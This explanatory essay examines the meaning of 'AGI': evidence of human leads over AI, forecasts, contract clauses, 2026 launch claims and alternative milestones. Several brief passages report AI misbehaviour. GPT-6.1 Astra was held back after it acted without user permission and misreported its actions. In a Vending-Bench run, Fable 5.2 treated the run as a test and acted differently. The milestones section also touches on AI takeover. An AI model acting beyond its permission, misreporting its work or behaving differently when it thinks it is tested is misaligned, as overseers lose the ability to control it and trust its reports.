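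Mollick is an expert, but he chose and judged these tasks himself, and no human worked on the same ones. He acknowledges that nobody, including him, has fully checked the economics paper. Kirgis and colleagues had the people who knew each question best evaluate the AI's answers, which is a more demanding test than impressing an experienced reader. Mollick also wonders whether some of the faults in the Auden course arose because he didn't specify what he wanted. Still, a good human designer would probably have asked him, or realised that a course meant to be fun shouldn't be mostly tests.

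### Where people still have a documented lead

A low AI score on a task isn't enough to show that people are better at it. Fable 5.2 scored 7.2 percent on the Legal Agent Benchmark and GPT-6 Astra scored 8.6 percent, according to thezvi. Those scores show a human lead only if lawyers do better under the same rules. Evidence of a lead also goes out of date quickly. Todd's spring 2026 list of several things that AI did worse than almost all humans illustrates this.

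Todd wrote that children could finish a Pokémon game and leading models couldn't. By June, Claude Fable 5 had finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only images of the screen and a minimal harness, according to Artvoice's *Fable 5 Is Anthropic's Most Capable AI Model Ever Released*. Todd also wrote that AI often failed at simple web navigation. Fable 5.2's later OSWorld results make it hard to maintain that almost everyone is better at ordinary computer use, though they don't prove that it navigates as well as people do.

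Another item was managing anything that takes more than a couple of days. In November, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* repeated Anthropic's account of an engineer who asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 other agents for eight days and produced a system that started up on a laptop, with windows, a login screen and an installer. This is the company's own description of a single success, but if it is accurate, AI no longer fails at tasks just because they are long, at least in programming, where agents can keep testing whether the code works.

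The table lists the leads that remain, with the newest evidence for each.

| What people do better | Evidence | Which people |
|---|---|---|
| Household physical work | In November 2026, no model got any laundry into the washing machine in a simulated home | Almost any adult, though nobody gave people the same simulated robot |
| Learning on the job | GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories in 2025; in November 2026, thezvi reported that Fable 5.2 struggled with memory while running a simulated business | Almost any adult for basic memory; the business test had no human comparison |
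| Client-ready work in many trades | Fable 5 matched professionals on 15.8 percent of projects in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety, and Fable 5.2 has since improved on that | A specialist in each trade |
| Open-ended research | The original researchers rejected both results in July 2026 | Researchers working on the same question |
| Judging one's own work | The Center for AI Safety found agents too optimistic about their work in July 2026; One Useful Thing described faults that Fable 5.2 missed in November | A demanding client or an experienced professor |

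The table omits running a project for weeks because the evidence conflicts. Todd's example was organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, which involves waiting for replies, dealing with delays and noticing when someone has misunderstood. Building an operating system doesn't test any of these skills. Mollick might have learned something about them if he had let Fable run his newsletter business.

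The best substitute so far is Vending-Bench, in which an AI manages a simulated vending machine business for a year. Fable 5.2 did poorly, paying about 40 percent more for its stock. But it had identified the run as a test and treated supplier failures and customer complaints as possible traps. Its caution partly explains the poor result, so the run is weak evidence of how it would handle a real business. Google says Gemini 4 Neon has the top score on the newer Vending-Bench 2, having made $16,843. Neither result shows whether an ordinary shopkeeper would do better.

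The evidence about judging one's own work also needs a qualification. Agents produced better RLI projects when a separate agent reviewed their work, so AI can find many of the faults it misses while working. People overlook their own mistakes too. Their advantage may be mainly that they know when to stop and recheck their work without being told.

AI is catching up in physical work, at least in simulations. On RoboDojo, which tests how well AI controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent, while GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 27.6 percent. Anthropic also showed Fable 5.2 using real robots to unscrew a bottle cap and solve a puzzle cube. An adult can do much more, such as walk into a stranger's kitchen and wash up, but these results weaken any claim that language models can't control a body at all.

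Learning on the job may be the most important of these leads, because it affects almost every kind of work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a feature that partly addresses this by letting the model keep notes and search its earlier work after its context window fills up, so it can recover an old requirement or test result. This should help a coding assistant recall why a fix failed several days earlier.

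But an AI system can remember earlier work without getting better at it. The RLI and GDPval can't show whether a system improves with experience, because nothing learned on one task carries over to the next. A better test would give people and AI systems the same unfamiliar job for several weeks, with the same feedback, and compare how much each improved.

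## How the word is used in forecasts, contracts and announcements

Researchers can test AI on puzzles or freelance projects without agreeing on what "AGI" means. Other people use the word to coordinate, by predicting when AGI will arrive, making payments depend on it, or announcing that a company has achieved it. If the concept is useful for these purposes, people should be able to rely on one another to mean roughly the same thing by it.

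### Forecasts

People can check a forecast of AGI only if it describes an event they could recognise. Metaculus, a website that gathers predictions from volunteers, has two well-known questions that do this. The question about "weakly general AI" requires one system to pass a Turing test, interpret ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of an American university admissions test, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The question about the "first general AI system" sets harder tests, including a two-hour Turing test and assembling a model car from a kit.

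The Forecasting Research Institute used a more demanding definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), under which AI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute asked its panel when most panellists would agree that AGI existed, so each forecaster also had to predict how the other panellists would use the word.

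In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. RAND, a policy research organisation, gives the results in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

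| Event | Forecasters | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus users, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| First general AI system | Metaculus users, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| High-level machine intelligence | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it | Superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records), spring 2026 | 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |
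| AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it | Experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Full automation of labour | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

The institute's dates assume that AGI will arrive this century, which makes them earlier than they would be without that assumption. The median expert gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving this century. Someone who agreed, and whose median date was 2050 if AGI did arrive this century, would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40 percent.

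Different definitions clearly explain some of the 88-year range in the table's dates, but they may not explain all of it. Metaculus users made both of their forecasts in the same month, and the one with the later date requires a machine that can handle small parts.

The 69 years between the two dates from AI Impacts are harder to explain. RAND's explanation, which language models mostly drafted and human researchers checked, is that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability. But AI Impacts told the researchers it surveyed to consider feasibility and ignore adoption in both cases. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too. The researchers seem to have given very different dates for nearly the same event, depending on whether the question made them think about tasks or whole jobs. RAND also notes that framing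 a survey question differently could move the answers by 10 to 15 years, even with the same definition. Much of the apparent disagreement about AGI may therefore come from people not having firm opinions about dates so far away.

Some disagreements about AGI are factual, so agreeing on a definition wouldn't settle them. RAND found that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and see the same data, often reach very different conclusions about how far present methods can go, how fast AI's abilities will grow, and how quickly the economy will change as a result.

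Chalmers's method of banning a disputed word helps to distinguish the two kinds of disagreement. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI in 2028 and another in 2045. Without using the word "AGI", each could predict when a machine will assemble the model car and when AI will be able to do nine out of ten office jobs. They disagreed only about the word if they now give the same dates, but they disagree about AI if their dates are still 17 years apart.

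Forecasts of AGI are more informative about direction than about dates. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date moved 13 years earlier for high-level machine intelligence and 48 years earlier for full automation. Metaculus forecasts also moved much earlier. Whichever definition is best, these shifts show that forecasters came to expect faster progress. For deciding when to act, though, RAND recommends specific events, such as AI completing a software project of several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research.

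### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and for several years its rights depended on whether OpenAI had attained AGI. According to OpenAI's web page about its corporate structure, OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened, using the charter's definition of AGI. Microsoft's licence and other commercial terms covered only technology from before that point.

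Under this arrangement, OpenAI could have cut off Microsoft's access to new technology by declaring AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain from a low threshold and Microsoft from a high one. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had privately agreed to define AGI as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profits. Profits are easier to check than general intelligence, but they are a poor measure of breadth. A narrow system might meet the definition by discovering a few very successful drugs, and a broadly capable one might fail to meet it because competitors could copy it cheaply.

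OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms of their agreement in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify it. OpenAI and Microsoft (2025) announced that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft could also use OpenAI's technology to develop AGI itself, but any models it built this way before AGI was declared would be subject to computing power thresholds far above what developers used to train the leading models of the time.

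A panel is a sensible answer to a conflict of interest, since neither company would decide the question itself. But the announcements didn't name the experts or describe a test for them to apply. Like everyone else, the panel would have had to choose whom to compare the AI with, on which tasks, and how well it had to perform, and a great deal of money would have depended on the answer.

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated jointly that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. Two months later they replaced the arrangement. Under the terms in OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP*, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft (2026) published the same terms. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products lasts through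 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The programmer Simon Willison, who compared the two statements on his blog, and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) took the phrase about technology progress to mean the end of the AGI clause.

A vague word can still be useful in a contract. Lawyers rely on phrases like "reasonable care", which courts have applied to so many cases that both sides can usually guess how a judge would rule. AGI had no such history and is much harder to verify than a calendar date, yet a single decision about it could have moved billions of dollars.

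The episode doesn't prove that AGI can't work as a contractual threshold. The companies renegotiated exclusivity, cloud services and payments at the same time, so one side may have given up the clause in return for something else. Their only explanation was that the amendment "simplifies the partnership". But both had good lawyers and strong reasons to get the wording right, and within six months of adding a referee they chose fixed dates instead. The gap argument couldn't have helped them much, since it doesn't identify the day anyone crosses the threshold.

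### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At the press briefing, the company's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that no contract depended on the term any longer and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." The technology writer Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes these remarks from a report in The New Stack.

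OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim to AGI, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads "the AGI era" as a historical claim. People date the smartphone era from the first smartphone, though it lacked many features of today's phones, and they might one day date the AGI era from Astra. On this reading, Brockman was predicting how people would look back, so no test available in September could have refuted him. He was less cautious in an interview with the newsletter Stratechery, which AGI Society quotes: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

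On September 6, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted, "AGI has arrived." Within hours the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". The consultancy Forrester quotes the exchange in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

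Huang had said much the same before Astra existed. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported in the spring that he and the physicist who invented the term had recently said AGI was already here. If they were right, AGI can't have arrived in September, unless Huang had since changed what he meant by the term.

OpenAI's executives gave different answers too. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, one expected AGI by the end of the year, another put progress at 80 percent, and Brockman talked about a spiritual concept. The article argues that such wide disagreement proves AGI hasn't arrived, because a real arrival would end the dispute. But people could still disagree after AGI arrived, just as Irving's passengers could argue about whether they had reached the Bay Area while standing in the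 middle of Oakland.

Two Australian researchers gave more specific objections in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This test is close to Kamradt's definition, and anyone with access to Astra could try it by giving a child the same tasks. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", asking which humans it meant, and smarter at what. She doesn't think Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But her argument supports withholding judgment, since without a stable definition nobody can establish that Astra *isn't* AGI either.

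### Astra against older tests

AGI Society, which publishes research on general intelligence, tried to supply the evidence that Brockman and Huang had left out. A week after the launch, it checked Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over decades. The table lists some of these tests, with the evidence available at the time. OpenAI reported most of the scores itself.

| Test | What a system has to do | Evidence about Astra |
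|---|---|---|
| Imitation Game (Turing) | Converse like a human | Only from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't explain from its design | Only from earlier GPT models |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
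| AutomationBench | Automate work that takes several steps | 41.4% |
| Marcus-Brundage tasks | Complete at least eight of ten varied tasks | At the launch, Marcus knew of no AI that had completed any |

A supporter of the claim that AGI has arrived could accurately quote the mathematics score, and a critic could just as accurately quote AutomationBench. AGI Society says that no test for AGI is generally accepted, and that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the abilities researchers have proposed as part of general intelligence.

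Some older proposals also require far more than answering questions on a screen. The coffee test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The Robot Student Test requires it to take university classes and earn a degree. Nils Nilsson's employment test measures what share of ordinary human jobs machines can do.

Days after the launch, OpenAI also announced a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It said a more capable internal model had produced the proof and Astra had then helped verify it. AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with the other model's work, and the same care applies to any claim that an AI matches humans.

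The last row of the table comes from a bet that Marcus made in 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They listed ten tasks for AI to complete by the end of 2027. Seven require skills that many people or professionals have:

- following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh
- answering questions about a new novel, including what it leaves unstated
- writing short biographies without inventing facts
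- learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- writing persuasive legal briefs without making up cases
- writing more than 10,000 lines of reliable code from a plain description
- translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The other three are writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, and making Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries. A system that completes eight tasks can skip only two, so it has to do at least one of these three.

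Forrester complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. It accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, since he also helped to develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. The tasks do demand more than that definition, since hardly any well-educated adult could do eight of them. But Marcus made the bet before the definition came out in 2025, and he and Brundage proposed eight successes as strong evidence of generality, not a requirement for it. A system that does all ten is very probably general, but a system might fail them all and still be as general as most people.

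Marcus wrote in *On Progress Toward AGI* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the tasks. That statement also deserves some caution, because he wins the bet if AI keeps failing. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof and its performance on the ARC games are at least similar to two of the tasks. They don't settle whether it can do those tasks, which require a system to handle arbitrary proofs and almost any video game.

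### Whom the word serves

Some critics think "AGI" is mainly useful for selling things. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call even "artificial intelligence" a marketing term that lumps together very different technologies. They argue that talk of humanlike machines attracts money and distracts people from the harm existing systems do. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term too, and largely blames OpenAI for how loaded it is.

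In August 2025, Sam Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". Around the time of Astra's launch, OpenAI's president was using the term to introduce a new product. At about the same time, Altman called it an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to Information Age.

The history of the Microsoft contract makes these announcements less informative. A formal declaration of AGI would once have started a process with large financial consequences, and Microsoft would have had a strong reason to contest it. By September 2026, OpenAI could talk about the AGI era without starting that process. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that have no direct consequences for the speaker, and a listener learns little from them when the speaker benefits from being believed. Huang benefits as well, because AI companies buy Nvidia's chips. This is a good reason to look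 at the tests instead of the announcements, though it doesn't show that Huang or Brockman was insincere.

People who deny that AGI has arrived have interests too. Marcus has a bet and a long record of scepticism to defend, and the ARC Prize Foundation would have less reason to design new tests if everyone agreed that AGI had arrived. Almost everyone in the debate has some interest in how the word is used, so having an interest is not enough to discredit someone's use of it.

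A speaker's motives also don't determine what a word refers to. Food companies print "natural" on all sorts of products, but an apple is still more natural than a boiled sweet. Goertzel and Legg settled on "AGI" when there was little money or publicity in the field, and the difference between general and narrow AI doesn't depend on how anyone later advertised AGI.

The marketing criticism is strongest when people change the definition to suit the products. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes how the usual meaning narrowed from a system that could do any human task, including physical ones such as making coffee or fixing a car. When robotics fell behind, many in the field lowered the requirement to tasks that a person could do at a computer, and more recently to only most of the "economically valuable" ones.

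### An official change of name

On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Earlier that month, he told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". Before the speech, he had asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65 percent of more than 50,000 respondents chose "super intelligence", according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'*.

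The order covers websites, reports, letters and other documents that aren't laws. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order changes no statute and places no obligations on private companies. For now, "super intelligence" has the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence". US law defines that term broadly enough to include software that makes predictions or recommendations for a goal people have set, so a spam filter could count as super intelligence.

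A White House fact sheet presented the new name, "Super Intelligence," as a better description of what the technology can do, but researchers already used the word for AI far above human level. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* warns of confusion and mentions a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and a colleague that would ban the development of superintelligence. Such a ban would cover nearly all of today's products in the sense federal agencies now use, but none of them in the researchers' sense. The government also now applies "super intelligence" to existing AI, although AGI is usually expected to come first and researchers still argue about whether anyone has reached it.

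The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term. On November 28, when that period ended, Trump wrote that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026). But only Congress can change the definition in the statute. Arnold & Porter advises companies to watch for such a change, because a broader or narrower definition could affect which products existing laws cover.

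## What "AGI" would mean once AI matches human breadth

The gap argument supports using the word "AGI" only while humans are more generally capable than any AI, so it would no longer apply if one system matched the breadth of the humans chosen for the comparison. What people should say then would depend partly on what that system was like, and it would probably not be much like a person.

### Why the last ability matters

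AI is already much better than people at some things, so it will still be better at them when it catches up on the rest. *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (Grace, 2015) gives the example of arithmetic, at which a "human-level" AI built that year would have been far better than any human. Her research group, AI Impacts (2014), had warned that the first machine to equal humans at every mental skill might seem "very super-human".

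A hypothetical AI's scores show how large the difference could be. A typical adult scores 100 on each of five abilities, and a score of 200 means doing twice as much work of the same quality in the same time. All of the AI's scores double every year.

| Ability | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 300 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Writing | 160 | 320 | 640 |
| Reasoning | 90 | 180 | 360 |
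| Planning | 70 | 140 | 280 |
| Learning on the job | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| **Mean** | **129** | **258** | **516** |

After two years, someone who judges the AI by its weakest ability will think it has only just reached human level, when its average ability is already five times the human average. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, warns that judging AI by its worst performance seems cautious but is closer to the opposite, because the worst score is the last to show how capable AI has become.

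The result depends partly on the assumption that everything improves at the same rate. Toner notes in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that the strengths could instead pull further ahead, or the weak spots could fill in, as many people expect. If developers worked only on the weak spots and the AI's strengths didn't improve, it would score 300, 160, 100, 100 and 100 at parity, for a mean of 152. That would make it better than a typical adult overall, but few people would call it a superintelligence. Parity could also take a very long time. *The shape of AGI* predicts that AI systems will remain impossible to compare directly with humans long after AGI, perhaps for longer than it takes to develop AGI.

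The date of parity also depends on whom the AI is compared with. Suppose that in each ability an expert scores 300 and the best any person or group can do is 1,000. With yearly doubling, the AI in the table would match a typical adult after two years, experts after about three years and seven months, and humanity as a whole after about five years and four months. Cost could add another delay. AI Impacts distinguishes AI that is human-level at any cost from AI that is human-level at human cost. A machine that could do everything a person can for ten billion dollars a year would match human ability without replacing any workers.

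### People who use AI

A person with an AI assistant is harder to match than a person alone. Coey's essay includes a simple model of this, based on what economists call O-ring production, after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. One bad part can ruin the whole product, so output is the product of the scores on all the tasks. If the work divides easily, each task goes to whoever does it better, and a team produces

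$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \max\{q_i^{H},\, q_i^{AI}\}$$

where $q_i^H$ and $q_i^{AI}$ are the human's and the AI's scores on task $i$. Take the first column of the table, with 100 counted as 1. A person alone produces 1. The AI alone produces $3 \times 1.6 \times 0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.25$, or about 0.76. The team produces $3 \times 1.6 = 4.8$, because the person does the reasoning, planning and learning.

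If every ability improved by 6 percent, the AI would overtake the person working alone. To match the team, its abilities would all have to improve fourfold, because only then would its weakest one reach human level and leave the person with nothing to add. In this model, AI therefore matches a human who uses AI exactly when it matches a human on every task. Real jobs are often hard to divide, as Coey points out, and handing work back and forth takes time, so AI might overtake the team somewhat earlier.

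### What happened to "human-level" chess

Computer chess has already gone through this, though with a single skill. Mac Hack, a program from MIT, became the first to beat a person in a tournament game when it defeated an amateur in 1967. In 1980 Carnegie Mellon University set up the Fredkin Prize, which offered awards for three higher levels of play. Belle won the master-level award in 1983, and Deep Thought won the grandmaster-level award in 1989. Deep Blue won the last award in 1997, 30 years after Mac Hack's win, by beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

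During those years, "human-level chess" was a good description of where the field was heading, but it wasn't precise enough for awarding prizes, so the organisers had to specify which humans they meant.

After 1997 people gradually became useless for measuring the best programs. Under the Elo system, which chess players use for ratings, a player rated $d$ points below an opponent can expect to score

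$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{\,d/400}}$$

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. *AI in Chess* (2026), a secondary summary, puts the gap between the best engine and the best human at about 820 points. That is only a rough estimate, since engines earn their ratings mostly by playing one another. But if it is right, the human would score about 0.009 points per game, or one draw in 57 games. Against an engine 100 points stronger still, the human would get one draw in 100. A champion would have to play hundreds of games to reveal which engine was better. If the two engines played each other, the stronger would score about 64 percent, so a short match would often be enough.

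Chess engines therefore replaced people as the standard, and people now use them to judge human play. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used the engine Rybka 3 to analyse games by engines and by human-engine teams. Human level is still a useful target for practice partners. Maia, a program from 2020, imitates the moves of players at a chosen rating, including their mistakes.

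Teams of humans and computers, known as centaurs, kept a role for people in chess after Deep Blue. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) explains that the human's main job was to decide which engine to trust when the engines disagreed. Engines later became so strong that having a human decide stopped helping, and a program can now make that choice too.

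The pseudonymous writer Gwern predicted that people would soon become a liability in fields besides chess, and that no human-machine team would stay useful for more than ten years. A reader objected in the comments on *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) that chess, unlike most human activities, has limited options and no hidden information. Gwern replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had themselves used chess to predict a bright future for human-machine teams. That is a fair criticism of their argument, but it doesn't show that other work will follow the same course as chess.

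Nobody needed a new word for chess programs that were better than people, because ratings from their games against each other showed which were better. It would be harder to replace "AGI" with a rating, because no single game could show which of two general systems is broader.

### AGI as a past event

In December 2025, Sam Altman proposed that people agree that AGI has already happened, that it "kinda went whooshing by," and move on to superintelligence, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. Agüera y Arcas dates it earlier, telling Musser, "We got AGI when we started to have language." He reasons that predicting the next word of any text requires a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a model that masters language can attempt an open-ended set of tasks.

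Describing AGI as a past event now would make an unresolved disagreement sound settled, and could suggest that gaps such as poor memory no longer matter. People who say AGI has arrived disagree about when it did, and others think it hasn't. Altman described the present as a "fuzzy period" in which only some people think AGI exists. A past event doesn't need an exact date, and vagueness causes much less trouble when no forecast or contract depends on it. Historians talk about the Renaissance without knowing what day it began, but they roughly agree about what it was.

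### AGI as a kind of system

"AGI" could also name a type of machine, as "aeroplane" covers everything from the Wright brothers' first aircraft to a jumbo jet. A superintelligent system would then still be an AGI. Mollick used the term in something like this way when he suggested calling the models of early 2025 "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He thought they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that people often needed expertise to know where to trust them.

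This keeps the contrast with narrow AI, which was the original point of the term. It also makes the category so wide that people need adjectives to specify which kind of AGI they mean. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) proposes two. "Functional" AGI does well-defined tasks under human supervision, while "robust" AGI can work alone. The article suggests that people who say AI has reached human level usually mean functional AGI, and that people who deny it mean robust AGI or superintelligence.

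The difference matters in practice. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because in tests it sometimes acted without the user's permission and didn't always report accurately what it had done. A system like that might be functional AGI, but it isn't robust. Someone told only that it was "an AGI" wouldn't know whether it was safe to give it unsupervised access to a company's bank account.

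### Superintelligence as the next target

In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and was starting to turn its attention to superintelligence, TIME reported. Toner recommends the word "superintelligence", at least to people who only want to say that AI still has a long way to go. She admits that it is as fuzzy as "AGI", but thinks it is still far enough from existing systems to point in a direction, as "AGI" was 20 years ago. This is the gap argument again, now applied to the distance between today's AI and something far above humans.

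Altman's own descriptions of superintelligence show how quickly the same problem could return. He has offered at least three tests:

- The world's scientific progress becomes three or even ten times faster, as Windows Central reported.
- AI makes scientific discoveries that people can't make on their own, which he told a German newspaper in September 2025, according to Fortune (2025).
- A system does a better job as US president, head of a major company or leader of a very large laboratory than any person can, even a person with AI's help.

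AI could pass any one of these tests without passing the others. A narrow drug-design program might discover something no person could have found. Millions of AI researchers might speed up science even if none was smarter than a good human scientist. The third test is the hardest because better AI also makes the people it has to beat more capable. Chess engines passed the equivalent test, but a president's job involves much more than choosing the best move.

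The word "superintelligence" is also starting to be used for existing products. The federal government adopted "super intelligence" as a name for all AI, and about a month later Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk began using it on earnings calls, according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*. The heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet continued to say "AI", and California's governor ordered state agencies to do the same. If the new usage spreads, nobody will be able to use "superintelligence" to refer to something that doesn't exist yet.

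### Specific milestones

Toner recommends more concrete terms when someone wants to predict that AI will change the world abruptly. She names four milestones, each with a reason to care about it:

- **Fully automated AI research** could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.
- **AI as adaptable as humans** could cause enormous job losses that never reverse.
- **Self-sufficient AI** would no longer need people for energy, chips or anything else, so it could dispense with them.
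- **AI that is conscious or otherwise has moral status** should radically change how people treat it.

None of these requires deciding whether AI is as general as a person. A system could automate AI research while being unable to cook, and a machine might have morally important feelings without being good at anything. This is an advantage because people can prepare for each event separately.

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra has worked out two of the milestones in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She calls AI self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had suddenly died. AI systems would have to run power stations, mine quartz, make chips and repair the robots that do this work. In early 2026 she thought AI would more likely than not reach this milestone within ten years. She chose it because an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient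 would also destroy itself. But AI could take over while it still depended on people for some physical work, so it would be unwise to wait for this milestone before acting. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she suggests tracking weaker versions, such as how many people a given population of AIs would need and how much expertise those people would need.

For AI research, Cotra asks what would happen if all the people stopped working. She distinguishes three stages:

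1. At "adequacy", AI can make at least some progress alone, however slowly.
2. At "parity", removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people. This differs from parity in breadth, because people might still be better at many of the tasks.
3. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed progress up, as in chess, where a human partner only adds expense.

These definitions are much clearer than most definitions of AGI, but someone still has to choose a threshold. Cotra earlier defined full automation of AI research as the point at which firing a leading company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25 percent, a figure she calls "pretty arbitrary". She warns in Planned Obsolescence that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can easily double or triple the forecast. AI might also reach adequacy without anyone noticing,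 because no company would hand its research to AI as soon as AI could barely manage it.

Toner's other two milestones are less clear. "As adaptable as humans" is close to the ARC Prize Foundation's definition of AGI, so people would still have to decide which humans to compare AI with, and on which tasks. Moral status is harder still to judge because there is no agreed test for consciousness in machines. Toner's milestones improve on "AGI" mainly by specifying what people are worried about, and only some of them make it easier to tell when it has happened.

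### Measuring how fast AI adapts

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. Because the number of possible skills is unlimited, they consider it hopeless to test them one by one.

Their case for SAI rests on specialisation. Living things with limited resources face trade-offs, so an animal suited to many environments is rarely the best in any of them. Goldfeder and colleagues expect the same of AI, and cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of what a specialist can do. They argue that tasks as different as protein folding and folding laundry should be done by different AI systems.

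A measure of learning speed has advantages over a definition that becomes useless once AI meets it. The measure would remain useful after AI overtook people, since one superhuman system can still learn faster than another. It would also include abilities that a list of human tasks leaves out.

But speed can be a misleading measure of learning. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and overtook a leading engine after about four hours of training. It used thousands of specialised chips and played about 44 million practice games in nine hours. Someone who played ten games a day for 60 years would play about 219,000. AlphaZero therefore learned faster than any person but needed far more games. Goldfeder and colleagues mention efficiency and realistic limits on resources, but their stated metric is speed alone, while Chollet's measure also counts experience.

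They also leave "useful" undefined and say that readers can choose economic value, social agreement or something else, which reopens the dispute about which tasks count. They object to using humans as the target, but their own definition requires AI to be able to surpass humans at every human task, a higher standard than most definitions of AGI set.

It is also unclear whether a single system has to meet that standard. Goldfeder and colleagues favour combining specialised systems, so a developer might achieve SAI by quickly producing a new specialist for each task. That would satisfy a company that needs protein structures predicted and laundry folded, but a collection of specialists wouldn't count as parity in breadth, which requires a single system.

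### Breadth without a human standard

The remaining option is to keep measuring breadth but stop treating human breadth as special. This fits Goertzel's view that the human level is arbitrary. Musser writes that Goertzel and other pioneers of AGI saw no reason to think humans are the pinnacle of intelligence. On this view, reaching human breadth would be an unremarkable point in AI's continuing development.

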